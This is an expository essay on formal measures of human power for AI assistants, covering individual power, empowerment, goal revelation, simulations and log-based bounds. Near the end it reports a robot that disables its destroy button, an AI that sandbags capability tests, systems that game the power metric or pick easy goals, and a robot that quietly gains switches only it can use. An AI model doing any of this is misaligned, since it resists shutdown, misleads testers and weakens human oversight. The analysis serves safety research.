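POWER requires a reward for every state, which is more detail than most people could give about what they want. A simpler approach is to treat a goal as a condition that an agent either meets or doesn't, such as catching the last train, and to ask how likely the agent would be to meet it if it tried. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build a measure of power from these probabilities. They want AI systems to protect people's power without guessing what each person currently wants, so they consider a wide range of goals that a person might have.

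### Individual power

For each candidate goal g, the capability C(g) is the probability that the agent would attain g if it pursued g, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the candidate goals:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and reduces the weight of goals the agent would probably fail to attain. An agent that can attain any of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits, so the measure roughly counts attainable goals. Ji and colleagues similarly relate empowerment to the number of skills an agent can execute. However, a skill need not achieve anything anybody wants.

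The table treats each of the eight outcomes as a goal and leaves out the discount. In the last row, a position from Tarsney's proof, the operator can raise any one outcome's probability to 30%, leaving the others at 10% each.

| System | Individual power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise source | 0 | −3 | 0 |
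| Amplifier, offset hidden | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset read | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine with one reliable button | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Machine that favours one outcome | 1.26 | −0.47 | 0.15 |

With the noise source, an operator has a 1/8 chance of attaining each of the eight goals. Each chance squared is 1/64, so the squares sum to 1/8, and the score is the base-2 logarithm of that sum, −3. With the drain, one goal is certain and the other seven are impossible, so the sum is 1 and the score is zero. The amplifier with a hidden offset scores the same as the noise source because the capabilities depend on what the operator would actually do.

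Negative scores are possible only if no candidate goal includes the present state. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, so at least one goal is always already attained and the score can't fall below zero. They set this requirement aside when they compare individual power with empowerment. If "stay as we are now" were added as a ninth goal, the noise source would score 0.17 bits and the drain 1 bit.

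### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, much as economists derive measures of inequality. For a single goal, they require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what would happen, to be zero when the goal is out of reach, and to be calculable one step at a time. These requirements don't fully determine how capability depends on probability, so they use the simplest option, a discounted probability, which they call a pragmatic choice.

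Their axioms for combining goals are more restrictive, and each one settles part of the formula:

1. The labels of the goals don't matter, and the score rises with every capability. If a goal is equally attainable in two states, its exact capability doesn't affect which state scores higher. Together these require a sum with one term for each goal.
2. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, so a capability of zero contributes zero.
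3. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score, so each term must grow faster than the capability itself.
4. Discounting every capability by the same factor never reverses a comparison. This makes each term a power of the capability, and the exponent must exceed 1 because of the previous axiom.
5. The scores of two unconnected situations add up, which requires a logarithm. An operator with two separate steerers therefore has 6 bits.

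The preference for reliability in the third axiom is the most debatable. With an exponent of 1, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, and so is a choice between two coin tosses that each decide between two further outcomes. With an exponent of 2, the choice between coin tosses is worth 0 bits, because its four capabilities of 1/2 contribute only 1/4 each.

The axioms don't fix the exponent, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2 for reasons of symmetry. The operator decides everything in the steerer, nature decides everything in the noise source, and neither has any choice in the drain. If the steerer and the noise source are opposites, they should be equally far from the drain, and only an exponent of 2 puts them at +3 and −3. This is a neat convention, but it gives little information about power.

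It also has the awkward result that the operator in the last row of the table, who has some influence over what happens, scores lower than someone with a drain, who has none. An operator with the same success rate for all eight goals needs a rate above 35% to score higher than someone with the drain.

The exponent partly brings back concentration. For a system that ignores its commands, individual power with an exponent of 2 is log₂ Σ p(x)², which is minus the "collision entropy", a close relative of ordinary entropy. The narrower the outcomes, the higher the score, even though nobody can choose among them. Heitzig and Potham also show that for a perfectly rational agent making one choice, with each outcome as a goal, individual power is at least

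max over p(a) of [I(A;S) − (ζ − 1) H(S|A)].

With an exponent of 1, this is empowerment. A higher exponent adds a penalty for any uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The noise source has 3 bits of that uncertainty and the drain has none, which accounts for the difference between their scores.

### What an observer could learn about the goal

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, published in November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the goal an agent pursues and the history that results. Suppose an observer knows that a taxi passenger wants to go to one of eight places, all equally likely. If the driver follows instructions, the observer can learn the passenger's goal by watching where the taxi stops,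 so goal revelation is 3 bits. It would be zero if the taxi always went to the station.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realized directed information ≤ empowerment.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the agent wanted whatever happened. If no history satisfies two goals at once, this guess is right at least as often as the agent succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. With N possible goals and a share e of wrong guesses, the remaining uncertainty is at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1), where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. One term covers whether the guess was right, and the other covers which of the remaining goals was the real one if it wasn't. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives

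floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^(individual power)/N.

If e is higher than the error rate of blind guessing, the floor is zero. With an exponent of 1, e is the average failure rate. Higher exponents make e larger than that, so the floor is still valid but lower. For eight goals that each succeed 90% of the time, the floor is 2.25 bits with an exponent of 1 and 1.77 bits with an exponent of 2.

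Goal revelation can't exceed the realized directed information because the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. The usual proof of this fails when agents react to what they see. Suppose someone secretly hopes for heads or tails, watches a coin land and says whether they got the result they wanted. Anyone who hears the answer can work out the hope from how the coin landed, even though the coin alone reveals nothing about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use Massey's theorem about channels with feedback. The difference between the two quantities is the influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of random actions. This difference is zero for an agent that never acts at random in pursuing a goal.

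The last inequality holds because empowerment is defined as the maximum directed information that any possible behaviour could produce, and the agent's actual behaviour is one of those behaviours.

The machine with one reliable button illustrates the whole chain. An operator who wants outcome 0 presses the reliable button, and one who wants any other outcome presses one of the random ones. With an exponent of 1, the floor is 0.07 bits. Goal revelation and directed information are equal, at 0.31 bits, because the operator never acts at random. Empowerment is 0.72 bits. The operator uses less than half of this capacity because only one goal in eight requires the reliable button. Using the full capacity would mean pressing it 55% of the time.

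This machine's individual power is 0.91 bits, which is higher than its empowerment. This doesn't contradict the chain, because only the floor calculated from individual power has to be lower than empowerment.

### Nine bits of useless influence

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person who wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. The person's controls include four buttons for the rooms and seven toggle switches that do nothing useful. A robot decides whether the buttons or the switches work.

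| Robot's choice | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the switches work | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the room buttons work | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or leave them all alone at each step. These eight distinguishable options give 3 bits a step, or 9 bits over three steps. With the buttons, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one, which makes thirteen histories and log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore make every room inaccessible. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

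As with the light switches and the missile button, a coarser description of the outcome would solve the problem. If the record contained only the room the person ended up in, the switches would give no empowerment and the buttons would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But choosing that description takes the same knowledge as writing the list of goals.

### A scrambled interface

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the right one 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody secretly swaps the two controls, an observer who knows about the swap can infer the person's goal from the outcome as well as before, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the person now never attains their goal, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

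The swap would not affect empowerment either. Mutual information depends on whether different inputs lead to different results, and swapping the results leaves them just as different. Training an AI assistant to maximize either quantity would therefore not favor a working interface over a scrambled one.

Whether the person has lost all power depends on their ability to discover the swap. Most people would notice it after a few attempts and start pressing the other button, which would restore their capabilities to 90%. The score of zero applies to someone who keeps using the old controls. That score suits a control that people use only once, such as an ejector seat, but is too pessimistic for a light switch.

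### Fifty thousand random states

The switches and the swapped controls are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in random situations. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state the agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was a candidate goal. They drew the outcome probabilities for each action at random, and the agent always took the action most likely to attain its goal.

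The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. An observer therefore learned about a fifth of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal. Of the rest, 1.687 bits were lost because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and 0.138 bits because two goals sometimes had the same best action, so even perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour would not have distinguished them.

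The next comparison was of how the measures rank the 50 states within each environment. A rank correlation of 0.75 here means two measures put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not given |

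The agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip, because two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Most disagreements were also small. The state with the highest floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement was lower in larger environments, and real environments are far larger than these.

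They also point out that their random states favour agreement. Every outcome was a possible goal, so the agent had no useless switches, and nobody had scrambled the controls. Adding useless switches or scrambling the controls could destroy the agreement. The simulation also used an exponent of 1, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out, so it doesn't show how the version that penalizes unreliability would rank the states.

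### A floor from interaction logs

The floor calculated from individual power needs the probability that people would attain goals they may never have pursued. A company can't read this from its records, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two figures that it could. One is the share P of sessions in which users attained the goal they were pursuing. The other is the average number K of the N candidate goals that a session satisfied, whether or not anyone wanted them. K/N is then the success rate that a goal chosen at random would have had by luck, and

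goal revelation ≥ P log₂ [P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)].

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between a success rate of P and a success rate of K/N. Suppose there are ten candidate goals, users succeed in 80% of sessions and the average session satisfies 1.5 goals. Luck would give a success rate of 15%, and the floor is 1.51 bits. If users succeeded in only 50% of sessions and the rate from luck stayed at 15%, the floor would fall to 0.49 bits. Unlike the other floor, this one allows a session to satisfy several goals.

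The comparison with luck is useful because it excludes results that would have happened anyway. Dahl likewise saw no power in commanding drivers to keep to the right, since they already do. If a system delivers the same popular result whatever users ask for, many of them will be satisfied, but P will be no higher than K/N and the floor will be zero.

A falling floor could therefore warn that users are losing control of a system, but it has weaknesses. The formula gives a positive number even when users succeed *less* often than luck would predict. In the example, the score would be 0.23 bits if every user failed, so the company has to check that P is higher than K/N. Somebody also has to label what each user wanted and what each session achieved. Finally, the formula assumes that users pursue all the candidate goals equally often, but people usually stop asking for things that a system won't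 do. The success rate could then stay high while the range of goals that people can attain shrinks.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training a system to raise its own score, because that would corrupt the measurement. For example, the system could steer users towards easy requests.

### Who lists the goals

Goal attainment uses a family of goals where POWER uses a distribution over rewards, and the choice of family affects the result nearly as much as the choice of distribution does. A family that includes every arrangement of the lights favours the person with the twenty switches, while one that covers only the city's fate favours the person with the missile button. The choice of sensor affects empowerment in the same way.

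Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score if some goals come in many more variations than others, or are much broader. They suggest instead treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a goal, which also makes the calculation easier. But the model can then distort the score in the same way. If it distinguishes a thousand arrangements of the furniture and only two conditions of the city, furniture will dominate the score. An AI that maximizes people's individual power and has any influence over the list or the model could also raise the score by choosing goals that are easy to attain.

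Someone must also decide whose power counts. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that an assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment can greatly reduce another's influence. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a later version of that work reports such losses for a bystander in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine individual scores so that losses to the least powerful people count most. In a typical version, the group's score is −log₂ Σ 2^(−individual power), summed over people. If two people have 1 bit each and one loses that bit, the group's score falls no matter how much power the other gains.

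### The model of the agent

Capabilities also depend on a model of how the agent would pursue each goal, so individual power can account for human error, which empowerment ignores. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is twenty times as likely to pick the option they want as to pick any other particular option. With 1,000 options, their empowerment is nearly 10 bits, but they pick the option they want only 2% of the time, and their individual power is −1.4 bits. Their individual power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options, so an assistant that maximized it would offer a menu of about that length.

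An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), used an unrealistic model of a person to encourage the robot to make commitments. The simulated person always expects the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. For example, a robot might have two buttons, one for each of two tasks. If the buttons have no labels, the person presses one at random and has an individual power of −1 bit, which is lower than if the robot ignored the buttons and always did the same task. Labelling the buttons gives a rational person 1 bit, so the robot has a reason to label them. This pessimistic model may be useful for designing an assistant, but measuring a person's power requires the most accurate model available.

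### Experiments with a locked door

In the 2025 paper's one experiment, a simulated person in a small gridworld wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that only a robot could open. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, and its reward depended only on the person's individual power, with every open square as a possible goal and an exponent of 2. During training, the simulated person learned to pursue each goal, and then the robot learned how to act. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

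The experiment shows that an agent can learn from the measure in a small world. But opening a door gives a person more places to go, which would also raise their empowerment, and Heitzig and Potham didn't train a robot on empowerment for comparison. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that individual power is the better reward.

The 2026 paper works out mathematically what a robot would do in a few simple situations, without training any agents. In one, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and the robot can ask for confirmation. Without confirmation, the person's capability is 0.89 after discounting for delay. One confirmation raises it to 0.96 and further requests lower it, so the robot asks once. In another, the robot can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed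 would permanently deprive people of its help. An AI that values human power can therefore still have a reason to resist people who want to get rid of it.

### From human power to an AI's power

The formula can also describe an AI system's power, with the AI as the agent whose goals vary. An AI system may be easier to model than a person, who can't be made to sincerely pursue many different goals. Testers can give the system each goal in turn in a simulated environment and count its successes. But the system might refuse some goals or deliberately fail at them, so the count could understate what it can do. The result also depends on how people would respond, since they would resist some goals much more than others.

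The list of goals is harder to write when the measure is applied to an AI system. A long list of things that people might want can omit a few without much harm. For an AI system, the most important goals to list are the ones nobody wants it to attain, and if the testers don't think of a dangerous goal, the score won't reflect the system's ability to attain it.

The preference for reliability also works against caution when assessing an AI system's own power. Ignoring options that would probably fail makes sense when an assistant is looking after people's power. But if an AI system has a 10% chance of success at each of eight catastrophic goals, an exponent of 2 gives it an individual power of −3.6 bits, lower than that of a machine that can only ever do one thing. An inspector concerned about catastrophes should therefore use a lower exponent, even though this breaks one of the axioms, or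 look at the individual probabilities.

Measuring only human power can miss growth in an AI's power. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls something in the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. To increase human power, the robot gives people the switches they can use and keeps the others, because handing those over would delay opening the next box. If each box has ten switches and people can read four of the labels, each box adds 4 bits to people's power and 6 to the robot's. The robot doesn't use its switches in this example, but it would if the next box opened only after somebody had flipped them.
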